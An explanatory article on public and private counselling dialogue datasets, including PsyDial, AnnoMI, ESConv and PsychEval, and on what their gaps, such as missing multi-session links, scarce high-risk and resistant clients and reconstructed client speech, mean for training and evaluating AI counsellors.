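# Gaps in public counselling dialogue datasets and their effect on the evaluation of AI counsellors

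## Counselling sessions and the data used to train and test AI counsellors

Counselling is a series of conversations in which a trained person helps a client with a psychological difficulty such as anxiety, depression or grief. The research literature uses "counselling" and "psychotherapy" almost interchangeably. An AI counsellor is a language model that takes the counsellor's part, usually in text. Its developers need written counselling dialogue to train and test the model, but real transcripts are private and expensive to prepare. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how dialogue written by language models has taken their place as training data, practice clients and tests. Judging whether it is a good substitute requires knowing what happens in real counselling.

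### A course of counselling

Most counselling takes several sessions. People who completed a course of talking therapy with England's National Health Service in 2024–25 had 8.4 sessions on average, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2024-25*. NHS England put the average at 8.5 for May 2026. *PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of simulated multi-session counselling, divides a course into one to three sessions of assessment and formulation, three to five of intervention, and one to three of consolidation and ending.

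During assessment the counsellor asks about the problem and its history, earlier treatment, medical conditions and the client's present circumstances. Assessment can continue throughout therapy, according to *Reflecting on Psychotherapy Practice for Psychologists*. The counsellor uses the answers to build a case formulation, which *Psychodynamic case formulations without technical language* defines as "a set of hypotheses about the causes, precipitants and maintaining factors" of the client's problems. Macneil, Hasty and colleagues (2012), in *Is diagnosis enough to guide interventions in mental health?*, describe a popular template called the "Five Ps": the presenting problem, predisposing factors that made the person vulnerable, precipitating events that set the problem off, perpetuating factors that keep it going, and protective factors such as friends or skills. The counsellor revises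 the formulation as new information comes in.

During intervention, the counsellor uses the techniques of a particular therapy and checks whether they help. If they don't, the counsellor goes back to the formulation or to the relationship with the client.

Endings vary more than the three-stage plan suggests. *Termination of psychotherapy* (Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran, 2025), a review of 67 articles, reports that counsellors using cognitive behavioural therapy usually raise the ending at the outset and space out the last sessions. But clients also leave without notice, and outside circumstances force some endings. One study in the review put the rate of premature endings at 66 per cent. Endings that both sides agreed on are associated with higher satisfaction and better outcomes, though agreement is presumably easier to reach with a client who is already doing well. A dataset in which every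 client reaches a planned farewell therefore reflects textbook descriptions of counselling more than actual practice.

### Conversations that resemble counselling

Emotional support, the sort of help a friend gives, is one of three other kinds of conversation found in the same datasets and surveys. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the widely used ESConv dataset of chats between crowd workers, defines it as support through social interaction "rather than professional counseling". The paper adapts a standard three-stage model of helping (exploration, insight, action), replacing insight with comforting because reinterpreting someone's behaviour is risky for an untrained supporter. It also leaves out challenging, the skill of pointing out a client's contradictions or irrational beliefs. A model trained on such chats will have few examples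 of what a counsellor does in the intervention stage.

In single-answer advice, a person posts a problem and gets one reply, with no follow-up question or second meeting. In a diagnostic interview, an interviewer goes through symptoms to decide which disorder, if any, the person has, which is different from formulation. Macneil and colleagues note that two people can share a psychiatric diagnosis with few or no symptoms in common. According to *A new conception and subsequent taxonomy of clinical psychological problems*, clinical psychologists do very little diagnosing but much case formulation.

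In *AROMA*, Ting, Pan and colleagues (2026) coded what supporters did in 7,515 conversations from 13 datasets covering peer support, counselling and motivational interviewing, a method that draws out the client's own reasons for change. Affirming was the behaviour most strongly associated with peer support, with an odds ratio of 5.35 (1 would mean no difference). Directing the other person was also more common in peer support (3.18), while reflecting was more common in motivational interviewing (2.25). Some of the peer-support pattern may come from ESConv itself, since Liu and colleagues taught their supporters to reassure and suggest. Even so, a model trained on all these conversations together is likely to learn to give more reassurance and advice than a counsellor would.

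Researchers pool emotional support and counselling datasets despite their differences. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026), a survey, lists both kinds in one table. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Note2Narr*, separate emotional support, counselling and psychiatric diagnosis, but they place PsyQA, a collection of 22,000 single answers, under counselling after introducing it as emotional support. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models*, treat a single therapeutic recommendation and a long counselling dialogue as the same computational task. This is defensible as software engineering, but it hides everything that depends on a second conversation. Pooling matters most when ESConv is used in place of real counselling. Gong and colleagues do this in their comparison of human and generated dialogue, where ESConv is the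 only dataset they class as "real".

### Kinds of therapy

Counsellors also differ among themselves. Pan and colleagues sort their cases into five kinds of therapy plus a mixture:

- Psychodynamic therapy, which descends from Freud, traces distress to unconscious conflicts and early experience and tries to bring them into awareness.
- Behavioural therapy treats problem behaviour as learned and changes the conditions that maintain it, for example through gradual exposure to a feared situation.
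- Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) works on the client's interpretations of events and has the client test them in practice.
- Humanistic and existential therapy, including Carl Rogers's person-centred therapy, relies on a genuine and accepting relationship in which clients find their own way forward.
- Postmodern therapy, such as narrative or solution-focused therapy, helps clients to retell a life story that the problem has come to dominate and to notice the exceptions.
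- Integrative therapy combines techniques or theories from several of these.

Other lists of therapies differ. *Schools of Psychotherapy*, a 2010 chapter, has no separate behavioural or postmodern tradition but includes systemic therapy, which looks for the problem in relationships, typically within a family. The University of Chicago's *Common Types of Therapy Weekly Tip* (2019) also describes interpersonal therapy, a usually short treatment that focuses on conflicts, isolation, life changes and grief. So the same session can have different therapy labels in two datasets without either label being wrong.

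### Training, testing and simulated clients

A training corpus is a body of dialogue from which a model learns, typically by predicting the counsellor's next utterance from the preceding dialogue. It needs to be large and varied. A benchmark is a fixed task with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. It needs material that the model hasn't already learned from and a scoring rule that produces meaningful scores.

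The same resource is often used both to train and to test AI counsellors. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) introduced a scoring system for AI counsellors and used its scores as the reward in training one. Clinicians' ratings of the model's CBT skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the automatic scores of 0.16 and 0.59, so the improvement was not just an artefact of the automatic scoring. However, the clinicians used the same scale as the software, and anything it does not measure could have stayed the same or got worse.

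One of the two benchmark designs is the fixed transcript test, in which the model reads a stored conversation up to some point and writes the next counsellor utterance. Every model gets the same material, which makes the test cheap and repeatable. But the client in the transcript cannot react to what the model wrote, so the test cannot show the effect of a clumsy question. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) makes the related objection that static, single-exchange tests can mislead because meaning in therapy develops over many exchanges.

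In a live test, the AI counsellor talks with a client who responds to what it says. Using real clients would expose distressed people to models that may counsel badly, so researchers use a language model instructed to play a client. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated client a profile with a life history, symptoms and a reason for seeking help. The benchmark stores these profiles but no dialogues, so each new AI counsellor holds fresh conversations with the same simulated clients. All twelve models tested, including the leading ones of late 2025, averaged below 4 out of 6, and scores fell in longer conversations.

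The quality of a live test depends on how realistic the simulated client is. Pombal and colleagues compared their simulated clients with psychologists playing the same profiles. Without instructions on style, the language model wrote almost ten times as much as the psychologists. The full instructions brought its text closer to theirs, but the comparison was still with professionals playing clients rather than with real clients. Huang and colleagues state that their simulator does not aim to reproduce every human nuance.

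### Judges and rating scales

Because expert time is scarce, most researchers score the conversations with an LLM judge, a language model that reads a transcript with a scoring guide and returns numbers. Across 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), the correlation between judges and human experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with open-ended counselling towards the low end. A judge's rankings deserve more trust than its absolute scores, because a high correlation means that the judge puts conversations in roughly the experts' order, but its scores can still be too high or too low. In *Mind Companion* (2026), the judge and the experts ranked the systems in the same order, but the judge gave one system 6.65 overall where the experts gave it 5.30.

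Experts are also an inconsistent standard. The four psychologists in Pombal and colleagues' study agreed only loosely when ranking conversations, with pairwise rank correlations from 0.12 to 0.39. The judge's correlation with their average was 0.38, about as high as the best individual psychologist's correlation with the other three.

One of the two clinical scales that recur in these tests is the Working Alliance Inventory, which measures how far client and counsellor agree on the goals and tasks of therapy and how strong their bond is. The original has 36 items rated from 1 to 7, as *Effectiveness of Telepsychotherapy Versus Face-to-Face Psychological Intervention for Perinatal Anxiety* describes. A short revision in *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?* has 12 items, including "I feel that ___ appreciates me". In *Representation Learning for Interpersonal and Multimodal Behavior Dynamics*,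 the client and the therapist each filled in their own version after every session. Pan and colleagues instead have an LLM judge complete the inventory from the transcript, so the score is an outside estimate of the bond, even when the client is simulated and no one felt a bond.

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale rates a therapist's competence in CBT. A trained rater scores a complete session from 0 to 6 on each of 11 items, for a maximum of 66. Six items cover general skills: agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and pacing. The other five cover guided discovery (using questions to help clients reach their own conclusions), focus on key thoughts and behaviours, strategy for change, CBT techniques, and homework. *An evaluation of the effect of an educational intervention* uses 39 as the threshold for basic competence, while *Relationships between clinician-level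 attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* uses 40. Rater agreement is moderate, at 0.61 in the latter study and between 0.51 and 0.74 in *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, which used a 14-item German version.

AI researchers change the scale when they borrow it. Huang and colleagues kept only nine items for their training reward. They dropped guided discovery and CBT techniques, the two items on which their clinicians agreed least, although both are central to CBT. Pan and colleagues report 9.19 on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale and 7.26 on the Working Alliance Inventory. Both figures exceed the maximum item score on the original instruments, so they are on a different scale and readers cannot compare them with the clinical threshold.

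### One client, three sessions

An invented case shows what a bare transcript lacks. Dana sees a counsellor eight times. One exchange survives from each of three sessions.

In the first session Dana says, "I sent a customer the wrong invoice in March. Now I read every email ten times before I send it, and I still lie awake." The counsellor replies, "That sounds exhausting. What do you think would happen if you read an email only once?"

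In the fourth she says, "I did the two emails. Nothing happened, but I think I got lucky." The counsellor asks, "What had you written down beforehand?"

In the eighth and last session, the client says, "My sister sent me her job application to check and I read it once. Then I nearly rang you." The counsellor says, "Nearly. What did you do instead?"

A fuller record might include a symptom score from the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, where higher scores mean worse symptoms.

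| Feature | First session | Fourth session | Eighth session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session link | Dana, 1 of 8 | Dana, 4 of 8. Homework from session 3: send two emails after one reading, and write down first what will go wrong | Dana, 8 of 8 |
| Symptom score | 14 | 15 | 6 |
| Therapy label | CBT | CBT | CBT |
| Skill labels | Reflection, open question | Open question, guided discovery | Restatement, open question |
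| Reasoning trace | Rereading may keep the fear going, because she never finds out what one reading costs. Ask what she predicts. | She did the task, so she trusts the plan, but she puts the result down to luck. Don't argue. Have her compare it with her own prediction. | She wanted reassurance and managed without it. Let her name what she did, since she will need it after today. |

Without links between the sessions, the three chats appear to be with three different people. A reader can't tell what "the two emails" refers to, or see why reading an application once matters without knowing about the ten readings. Linking the sessions lets a tester check whether an AI counsellor remembers the homework and fault it for setting the same task again.

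The fourth session sounds like progress, but Dana's symptom scores are no better than when she started. Anyone judging from the transcript alone would probably have guessed a lower score.

The therapy label determines what counts as a good reply. A person-centred counsellor might have kept the focus on Dana's feeling that she had been lucky, and a psychodynamic one might have asked whose anger she was expecting. Neither reply would be a mistake, but a judge using the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale would mark both down.

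Skill labels let researchers count how often a counsellor uses each skill and train a model to use specific skills. Their value depends on how finely they distinguish between utterances. Under the eight labels of Liu and colleagues, the counsellor's fourth-session utterance is a "Question", the same label that "How was your week?" would get.

The reasoning trace records why the counsellor asked Dana the question. Pan and colleagues' traces cover the client's state, the state of the alliance, the choice of skill, and the tone and pace. A counsellor who had forgotten what the homework was could have asked the same question, and a model could not learn the difference from the transcript alone.

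## Which counselling dialogues are open, and whom they cover

Few people outside a clinic see a record as full as Dana's. Researchers' options depend on who may use a dialogue and who produced its words, but the labels "public" and "real" tend to blur this distinction. Xinling contains 2,382 text-based counselling dialogues between real clients and counsellors on a Chinese platform, but outsiders cannot download it. *PsyDial* (Qiu and Lan, 2025) made a freely downloadable dataset from it by having a language model write everything the clients say. AnnoMI is also free to download, and people spoke every word of it. According to *Words Caught in the Heart* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), they were demonstrating motivational interviewing for teaching.

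Datasets are usually classed by access as public, restricted or private. Anyone can download a public dataset, the holder of a restricted one decides who gets it, and a private one stays with the people who collected it. A licence sets what users may do with the files. The licence of PsyDial-D4, the main version of Qiu and Lan's dataset, lets users change the dialogues and pass them on, provided they keep the licence and credits and mark their changes. AnnoMI's makers placed it in the public domain, which removes those conditions. ConsistentMI, a set of simulated clients and conversations derived from AnnoMI, is in a public repository with no separate licence for the data, so anyone can read it but users have to guess what else they may do with it. Xiao and colleagues used all three datasets. For ConsistentMI, they plan to share links, case numbers and code but not the dialogues, which stay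 under the original authors' terms.

### From clinical recordings to generated dialogue

The nearest thing to Dana's record is a video of a real session with questionnaires attached. *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (Hallmen, Funk and colleagues, 2026) uses 106 such sessions from a training clinic in southwest Germany, involving 88 patients and 53 therapists. Nobody outside the project can obtain the recordings. Patients there had a form of CBT in weekly sessions of about 50 minutes, with an average of 32 sessions per treatment, so the 106 sessions are probably less than 4 per cent of those these patients had.

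Licensed transcripts are easier to obtain. The publisher Alexander Street sells libraries access to a collection of therapy transcripts, some from long courses of therapy with a single client. People at a subscribing university can read them, but a researcher who trains a model on the transcripts can't freely share them, so another team needs its own subscription to repeat the work.

Videos that are already online avoid this problem. AnnoMI, HOPE and RealCBT all consist of transcripts of counselling videos. The owners of the videos in AnnoMI gave explicit permission to transcribe, analyse and release them. The owner of a video may not be the client in it, but this matters much less in a teaching demonstration than it would if the client were a patient.

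Role-play dialogues don't involve patients, so they put no patient's confidences at risk. In KokoroChat, a Japanese dataset, trained counsellors played the clients as well as the counsellors. But a counsellor who plays a client knows what the other counsellor is trying to do, and may well help them do it.

Reconstructed dialogues are real material rewritten by a language model. PsyDial is the most carefully documented case. Qiu and Lan reasoned that clients reveal far more about themselves than counsellors do, so they kept the counsellors' side and replaced the clients'. For each Xinling dialogue, software compared everything the client had said with 5,016 long posts from PsyQA, the Chinese question-and-answer collection, and selected the three most similar. Qiu and Lan then removed every client utterance and had GPT-4o fill the gaps in order, guided by the counsellor's replies and one of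 the three posts. If the original client had trouble with a manager, the new client might have a similar problem taken from a PsyQA post.

Counsellors' turns can also reveal clients' personal details, because reflecting a client's feelings often means repeating what the client has just said. Two expert counsellors therefore reviewed the counsellors' turns and replaced names and ages.

The three versions did not read smoothly, because replies meant for one person now answered another. When GPT-4o compared models trained on the different versions, the one trained on the original dialogues won about 62 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. So Qiu and Lan added a last step that revised the counsellors' utterances to fit their new clients, producing D4. D4 is therefore not a reliable record of what either side said in a session. The counsellors' own utterances are in D0m, a companion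 release in which the client's side is blank.

Two other reconstructed datasets keep less of the original talk. A language model generated the 3,084 dialogues in CPsyCounD, the CPsyCoun project's dataset, from counselling reports. Counsellors record what they think is worth writing down, so the reports presumably left out most of the hesitations and dead ends. Psych8k consists of 8,187 single question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 derived from 260 recordings of real counselling.

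Generated dialogues have no source session. SmileChat has 55,165 conversations, each expanded from a single question and answer by the SMILE method. According to *LONGCOUNSEL-8* (Li, He and Wu, 2026), CACTUS contains CBT sessions that a language model wrote around invented clients. The paper's own dataset, LongCounsel-8, came out in September 2026. Its client profiles come from the real counselling cases behind PsychEval, its depression scores from a long-running health study, and the length and form of its utterances from RealCBT. Two copies of a language model wrote all the dialogue, one as counsellor and one as client.

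| Dataset | Client's words | Counsellor's words | Language | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German clinic sessions | Patients | Therapists | German | 106 sessions, 88 patients | Private |
| Xinling | Clients | Counsellors | Chinese | 2,382 dialogues, average 38.7 turns | Private |
| AnnoMI | Speakers in teaching demonstrations | Speakers in teaching demonstrations | English | – | Public domain |
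| ESConv | Crowd workers | Crowd workers | English | 1,053 dialogues, average 14.1 turns | Public |
| PsyDial-D0m | Blank | Counsellors, with names and ages changed | Chinese | 2,382 dialogues | Public |
| PsyDial-D4 | GPT-4o | Counsellors, then revised | Chinese | 2,382 dialogues, average 37.8 turns | Public, Apache-2.0 licence |
| Psych8k | GPT-4, from recordings | GPT-4, from recordings | English | 8,187 single exchanges | Public |
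| CPsyCounD | Language model, from reports | Language model, from reports | Chinese | 3,084 dialogues, average 8.1 turns | Public |
| SmileChat | Language model, from single exchanges | Language model, from single exchanges | Chinese | 55,165 dialogues, average 5.7 turns | Public |
| LongCounsel-8 | Language model | Language model | English | 7,749 cases of five sessions | Public |

Qiu and Lan record only that the files for ESConv, Psych8k, CPsyCounD and SmileChat are open, so anyone who wants to build a product on them would need to check the terms. LongCounsel-8 is the only public dataset in the table that links several sessions to the same client. Qiu and Lan use "long-term" to mean that each of PsyDial's conversations is long, unlike those in the many datasets whose dialogues run to fewer than 15 turns.

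### Real, semi-real or synthetic

Researchers disagree about what to call these datasets. Gong and colleagues call ESConv "real", while Qiu and Lan list it as crowdsourced and consider reliance on simulated conversations a weakness of the field. Qiu and Lan call Psych8k "synthetic", although it began with recordings of real sessions. They call PsyDial, which began with real chats, "semi-real", but in the same paper they also describe their work as a release of "real-world, long-term counseling dialogues". Xiao and colleagues call PsyDial reconstructed.

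"Semi-real" fits the versions of PsyDial in which the counsellors' utterances are still close to the originals, but Qiu and Lan's own word counts suggest that it overstates how real D4 is. An automatic count of the topics clients discuss fell by only 4 per cent between Xinling and D4, but the clients' vocabulary fell from 41,231 different words to 21,723. The total number of client words stayed almost the same, at about two million. The counsellors' vocabulary shrank from 25,100 words to 16,421, even though they said about a quarter more.

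Qiu and Lan nevertheless argue that PsyDial is unusually diverse. They multiply the percentage of words that are distinct by the number of distinct words per dialogue, and on the client side D4 scores 9.94 against 0.40 for SmileChat. But this measure lowers the scores of large collections, because new words become rarer as text is added. SmileChat has 23 times as many dialogues as D4 and more than twice as many distinct client words. Xinling is the better comparison because it has the same number of dialogues as D4, and its clients score 35.66.

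AnnoMI's dialogues were spoken by people, but they come from demonstration videos. They are suitable for testing whether a model can recognise a reflection or an open question, since the counsellor is there to show those skills. They are much less reliable for learning how clients behave, because a client in a teaching video presumably cooperates enough for the lesson to work.

This affects Xiao and colleagues' own study. They built Pandora, a simulated client meant to speak like a particular individual, and tested it on 115 cases by comparing its utterances with those of the client in the source dialogue. Of these cases, 97 came from PsyDial-D4, so in more than four-fifths of the test Pandora had to match a client whose words GPT-4o had generated by filling in blanks. Pandora scored 0.566 on the main measure of similarity, higher than every rival. The study shows convincingly that planning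 a client's style separately brings the simulation closer to the client it imitates, but gives much weaker evidence that this makes it more like a real person. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their reference dialogues are not all verified human speech.

Users of a dataset will have to rely on its documentation to find out who wrote it, because they will not be able to tell from reading the dialogues. In the same study, two counsellors and two researchers on synthetic data judged whether single client utterances sounded like AI. They saw one utterance from the source dialogue in each of 45 cases, along with utterances from the simulators. All but 18 of the 115 cases came from PsyDial, so GPT-4o must have written at least 27 of the 45 source utterances. Yet the judges marked source utterances as AI-like in only 8 of 180 judgements. They had been told not to mark an utterance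 when the evidence was thin, which kept the number down, but under the same instructions they marked between 43 and 67 per cent of the utterances from the five rival simulators.

Documentation also shows that datasets often reuse the same material under new names. Xiao and colleagues used four datasets, including AnnoMI and ConsistentMI, which is derived from AnnoMI. A third, Eeyore, collects conversations about depression from existing forum, counselling-demonstration and emotional-support datasets. A result that holds across all four has therefore had fewer than four independent tests.

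### Why clinical recordings stay closed

Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems*, list 89 datasets collected from real people in clinical research, of which 22 are public, 17 restricted and 50 private. The public ones are of little use for counselling, since 15 contain brain scans or recordings of the brain's electrical activity and only five include any text. The one dataset they label as counselling, MEDIC, has 38 recordings from 10 participants and is restricted. They searched mainly by the names of disorders, so they may have missed some counselling collections, but they seem unlikely to have missed a large public one.

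The first reason they give is privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation in the European Union and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in the United States both restrict the use and sharing of health information. Neither law forbids research on therapy sessions, but both require the holder of the data to justify every transfer, including a public release that lets anyone download it.

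Consent is a second limit on sharing, and it can be stricter than the law. The patients in Hallmen and colleagues' study learned before therapy began how the project would use their data for research, and they could decline. They did not give written consent to public sharing, but they may have refused or may never have been asked. If nobody asked, clinics in future studies could add the question to their consent forms, though they would still have to respect any refusal.

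The terms of consent also govern what researchers may do with the data in private. Because of these limits, Hallmen and colleagues ran all transcription and analysis on their institution's own machines, sent nothing to outside companies, and published their code but not their trained models. They point out that neural networks can memorise individual training examples. With 88 patients, a memorised example may be one person's disclosures. Qiu and Lan removed the client's side of each dialogue before sending it to GPT-4o, to stay within the terms that Xinling's clients had accepted.

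Somebody might also recognise the client. Removing names is laborious but possible, but a client's story more often identifies them. Even with Dana's name, her employer and the month of her mistake deleted, a colleague who read about the wrong invoice and the sister's job application might still know who she was. Qiu and Lan blanked out everything the clients said because they knew of no software that could reliably find the sensitive parts of a counselling dialogue.

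Experts compared 500 randomly chosen dialogues in D4 with the originals and found no private content carried over. Given the sample size, private content could still remain in up to about 0.6 per cent of dialogues, or some 14 of the 2,382, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That risk is low and perhaps acceptable, but achieving it meant losing the clients' own words.

A full transcript can harm a client whose identity is already known. Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* describes a nurse practitioner who lost her job while pregnant, began counselling through the messaging service Talkspace, and later brought a discrimination claim against her former employer. The employer's lawyers obtained a court order for her records, which gave them access to every word she had typed to her therapist. A therapist who met her in person would have had only a few sentences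 of notes to hand over. The case shows why a client might refuse to let anyone keep a transcript, but it isn't evidence that anonymisation fails, because the records were already tied to her. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Proof News that people can "very easily" re-identify anonymised information, but the article gives no example from therapy.

### What companies hold

Some companies have been less cautious than academic researchers and have collected far more data. Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen, told an investment conference that the service had "8 billion words, 140 million messages, 6.2 million assessments", according to Proof News. PsyDial-D4 contains about 3.9 million words, counting both sides of the dialogues. Talkspace's collection is roughly two thousand times that size, although English and Chinese word counts are not quite comparable.

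Talkspace used its records to build Tee, a chatbot it launched in June 2026 as a mental health guide. According to Cohen, Tee is not therapy and does not diagnose. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice* (2026) puts the material behind Tee at about 450 million pieces of data, including diagnoses, interventions, treatment goals and appointment notes. In Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace sees big opportunities to lead AI in mental health*, Cohen says that the company trained its language model on "hundreds of millions of anonymized therapy transcripts". If a transcript is the record of a conversation, this cannot be right, because 140 million messages cannot make up hundreds of millions of conversations. Cohen was probably counting messages, notes and entries on forms. It seems well established that Talkspace trained a model on material from real therapy,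 but the company has not made clear to investors or reporters how much of that material was dialogue.

Clients gave up this material on looser terms than the German clinic set. Proof News found that, under its privacy policy, Talkspace may use chat, audio and video to "develop new products". Residents of the European Union can opt out of some processing of their data. Americans have no similar opt-out under the policy, though they can ask the company to delete the data it holds on them.

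SimplePractice, whose software about 250,000 therapists use for scheduling and billing, has been more careful, though it still provoked an argument. Its Note Taker tool transcribes session audio and drafts the therapist's notes. In 2026 the company decided to keep these transcripts (ClearHealthCosts, 2026). Therapists who enabled the tool on or after June 16 are included unless they opt out, and earlier users are included only if they opt in. The company first strips each transcript of the 18 categories of identifier covered by HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" method and removes its links to the client, therapist and practice. According to SimplePractice, only a limited number of authorised staff can then open the transcripts.

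SimplePractice denies critics' suspicion that it wanted to train an AI therapist. Its spokesperson told ClearHealthCosts that staff use the transcripts to improve the instructions that guide Note Taker, that "no AI system learns directly from session content", and that the company doesn't use them to build any product that delivers therapy. There is no good reason to disbelieve this, and it is wrong to cite the affair as a case of a chatbot learning from secretly kept sessions. The Psychotherapy Action Network, an advocacy group for therapists, has a better objection. It asks whether clients understand how their sessions may help to develop commercial technology, and whether people could be identified from what remains. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers doesn't cover details such as the wrong invoice, which can therefore remain in a transcript.

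Other companies disclose less. Slingshot AI advertises its chatbot Ash as trained on a "large-scale dataset of proprietary expert data", according to another ClearHealthCosts article. That could mean recorded sessions, role-play by professionals or advice written for the dataset. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that hospitals' contracts for AI recording tools differ widely on whether the vendor may train models on the recordings. The health provider Kaiser says nobody uses its data for this.

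Secrecy about training data extends beyond companies. In *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies of counselling chatbots and found that developers rarely disclosed where their training data came from or how it was annotated. Yet the review rates most of the studies as sound on dataset reporting. Presumably a study could earn that rating by giving the size and format of its data, which don't show whether the chatbot learned from patients, actors or another chatbot.

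### Languages, ages and difficult clients

Most open counselling dialogues are in Chinese or English. Qiu and Lan compare six datasets in Chinese and four in English, though they chose these two languages deliberately. KokoroChat adds Japanese. Of the 89 datasets in Mandal and colleagues' wider clinical list, 37 come from the United States, 17 from China, and none from India or any African country. Reviews can make the imbalance look greater than it is, since Cho and colleagues accepted only studies published in English, and some datasets in other languages have probably gone unnoticed. Still, a developer training a counsellor for clients in Lagos or Mumbai will find little data to start from, and translated American or Chinese dialogues would retain their assumptions about family, work and what people tell a stranger.

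Even within one language, a dataset can cover a narrow range of people. All of Xinling, and therefore all of PsyDial, comes from one Chinese platform, where counsellors mostly took a client-centred approach of listening and reflecting. LongCounsel-8 has 7,749 cases, but testing a system on all of them covers only 369 invented clients. Most of these client profiles appear about twenty times, with different courses of depression and different models writing the dialogue.

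Age is harder to judge because the inventories have no column for it. Mandal and colleagues tabulate disorder, size, country and access, and Qiu and Lan tabulate language and length. The patients in the German clinic were 35 on average. Talkspace has contracts to serve teenagers in New York, Seattle and Baltimore County, so it may hold many adolescent counselling dialogues that outside researchers cannot use. To test an AI counsellor on fourteen-year-olds or people in their eighties, a developer will have to search each open dataset for clients who mention their age.

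The most serious gap concerns clients at risk of suicide. LongCounsel-8 sets each simulated client's level of depression with the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question on thoughts of self-harm. A client could still bring the subject up, but a tester could not use the labels to tell whether it should have come up or whether the counsellor missed it. The clients' depression is also mild on average, with a mean score of about 6 out of 24, where 10 is the usual cutoff for probable depression. The scores come from a health study and may reasonably reflect a general population, but people who seek counselling are likely to be worse off. Developers have not made up for the missing data in their own testing either, as none of the 20 studies that Cho and colleagues reviewed had systematically checked its chatbot's safety with high-risk users.

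Dialogues with resistant clients are scarce too, and the known examples are generated. In MIRROR, described by Li and colleagues, a language model writes therapy dialogues in which the client resists the counsellor. Demonstrations and role-play are unlikely to fill the gap, for the reasons given above. Xiao and colleagues identify a less obvious omission, which is clients who can't explain their troubles clearly. Researchers usually build a simulated client from a case formulation, and the simulated client then tends to describe its troubles as clearly as the formulation does. Real clients often come to counselling because they can't do this. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a client who habitually belittles her own achievements might say only that praise makes her uncomfortable. An AI counsellor trained on clients who diagnose themselves gets little practice in working out what the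 trouble is.

Nearly all the open dialogues are text. Little is lost for Xinling and PsyDial, because the original counselling took place in writing. AnnoMI, HOPE and RealCBT began as video, and their transcripts omit tone of voice, pauses and facial expressions. MIRROR adds facial cues to its dialogues, but its clients are invented. Most video recordings of real patients are private or restricted, such as the German sessions and MEDIC.

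Hallmen and colleagues offer some evidence of how much a transcript loses. They tried to predict patients' questionnaire scores from the words, voices and faces in the 106 sessions, and found that the three sources complemented one another. With the best settings for each questionnaire, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.41. This is modest, and probably somewhat too high, because they chose the settings after seeing the results. Four trained raters had also tracked the patients' emotions through each video. When a patient's words and expression disagreed, the raters went by the face and voice, which a transcript doesn't include.

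## Several sessions with the same client

A transcript loses still more information when it isn't linked to the client's other sessions. A multi-session dataset identifies which sessions belong to the same client and keeps them in order, so Dana's eight sessions would form one case.

Evaluating an AI counsellor over several sessions requires dialogues in which the same client returns after time has passed. Qiu and Lan's PsyDial has long dialogues, but each covers only one session. CACTUS has many clients, with 31,577 dialogues by Pan and colleagues' count, but each is also a single-session case. Splitting one conversation in two doesn't create a second session, because no time passes between the parts. In the week between real sessions, Dana might send the emails, put them off, or have a row with her manager. Her counsellor sees other clients in the meantime and can rely only on notes and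 memory.

### What only linked sessions can test

Memory is the obvious example. Within one conversation, the model can usually still access everything the client has said. A developer has to decide what to carry over between sessions, and a test can show whether the important details were kept. If the summary of Dana's third session records only that she agreed to try a behavioural experiment, the counsellor in the fourth can't ask about the two emails.

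A single session can show whether an AI counsellor sets homework, but evaluators need the next session to see whether it follows up. The counsellor also needs to know the client's earlier goals to revise them, and how the client was doing before to recognise a setback. When counselling ends, it needs this history to help the client see what has changed, even though it could write a warm farewell without it.

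There is some evidence that models trained on single sessions fail at counselling the same client over several sessions. In *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small language model on different counselling datasets, four of them single-session. GPT-4o then played 100 clients, each of whom saw every AI counsellor for six sessions. After two sessions, the counsellors trained on single-session data mostly repeated the conversation they had had before. A test of only the first session would not have shown this repetition.

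The counsellor trained on the paper's own multi-session dataset, MusPsy, kept improving its alliance scores and its clients' moods. This result is less certain than the finding about repetition, because GPT-4o played the clients, reported their moods and did the scoring. The underlying model, Llama 3 8B, also dates from 2024, and current models may well repeat themselves less.

### How PsychEval builds a case

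The sessions in PsychEval, Pan and colleagues' dataset, are reconstructions written by GPT-5, but the clients come from 369 case reports, each a counsellor's published account of treating one person. Many of the reports appeared in two peer-reviewed Chinese journals, *Psychological Monthly* and *Theory and Practice of Psychological Counseling*.

According to Pan and colleagues, a model told to turn a report straight into sessions tends to add invented material, lose clinical detail and fail to carry over what happened in earlier sessions. They therefore have it first fill in a structured record that includes a client profile. In one example, the client is a 25-year-old postgraduate student who is anxious and tearful after conflict at home. Her profile notes that when she was in the third grade, her elder sister blamed her for something and her mother beat her for it.

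The record also contains a plan for the whole course of counselling. For each session, the plan gives a theme, the parts of the profile to bring up, quotations or tasks from the report, and a clinical reason for the timing. Where the report quotes the actual counselling, the model copies excerpts of three to five turns as examples of style.

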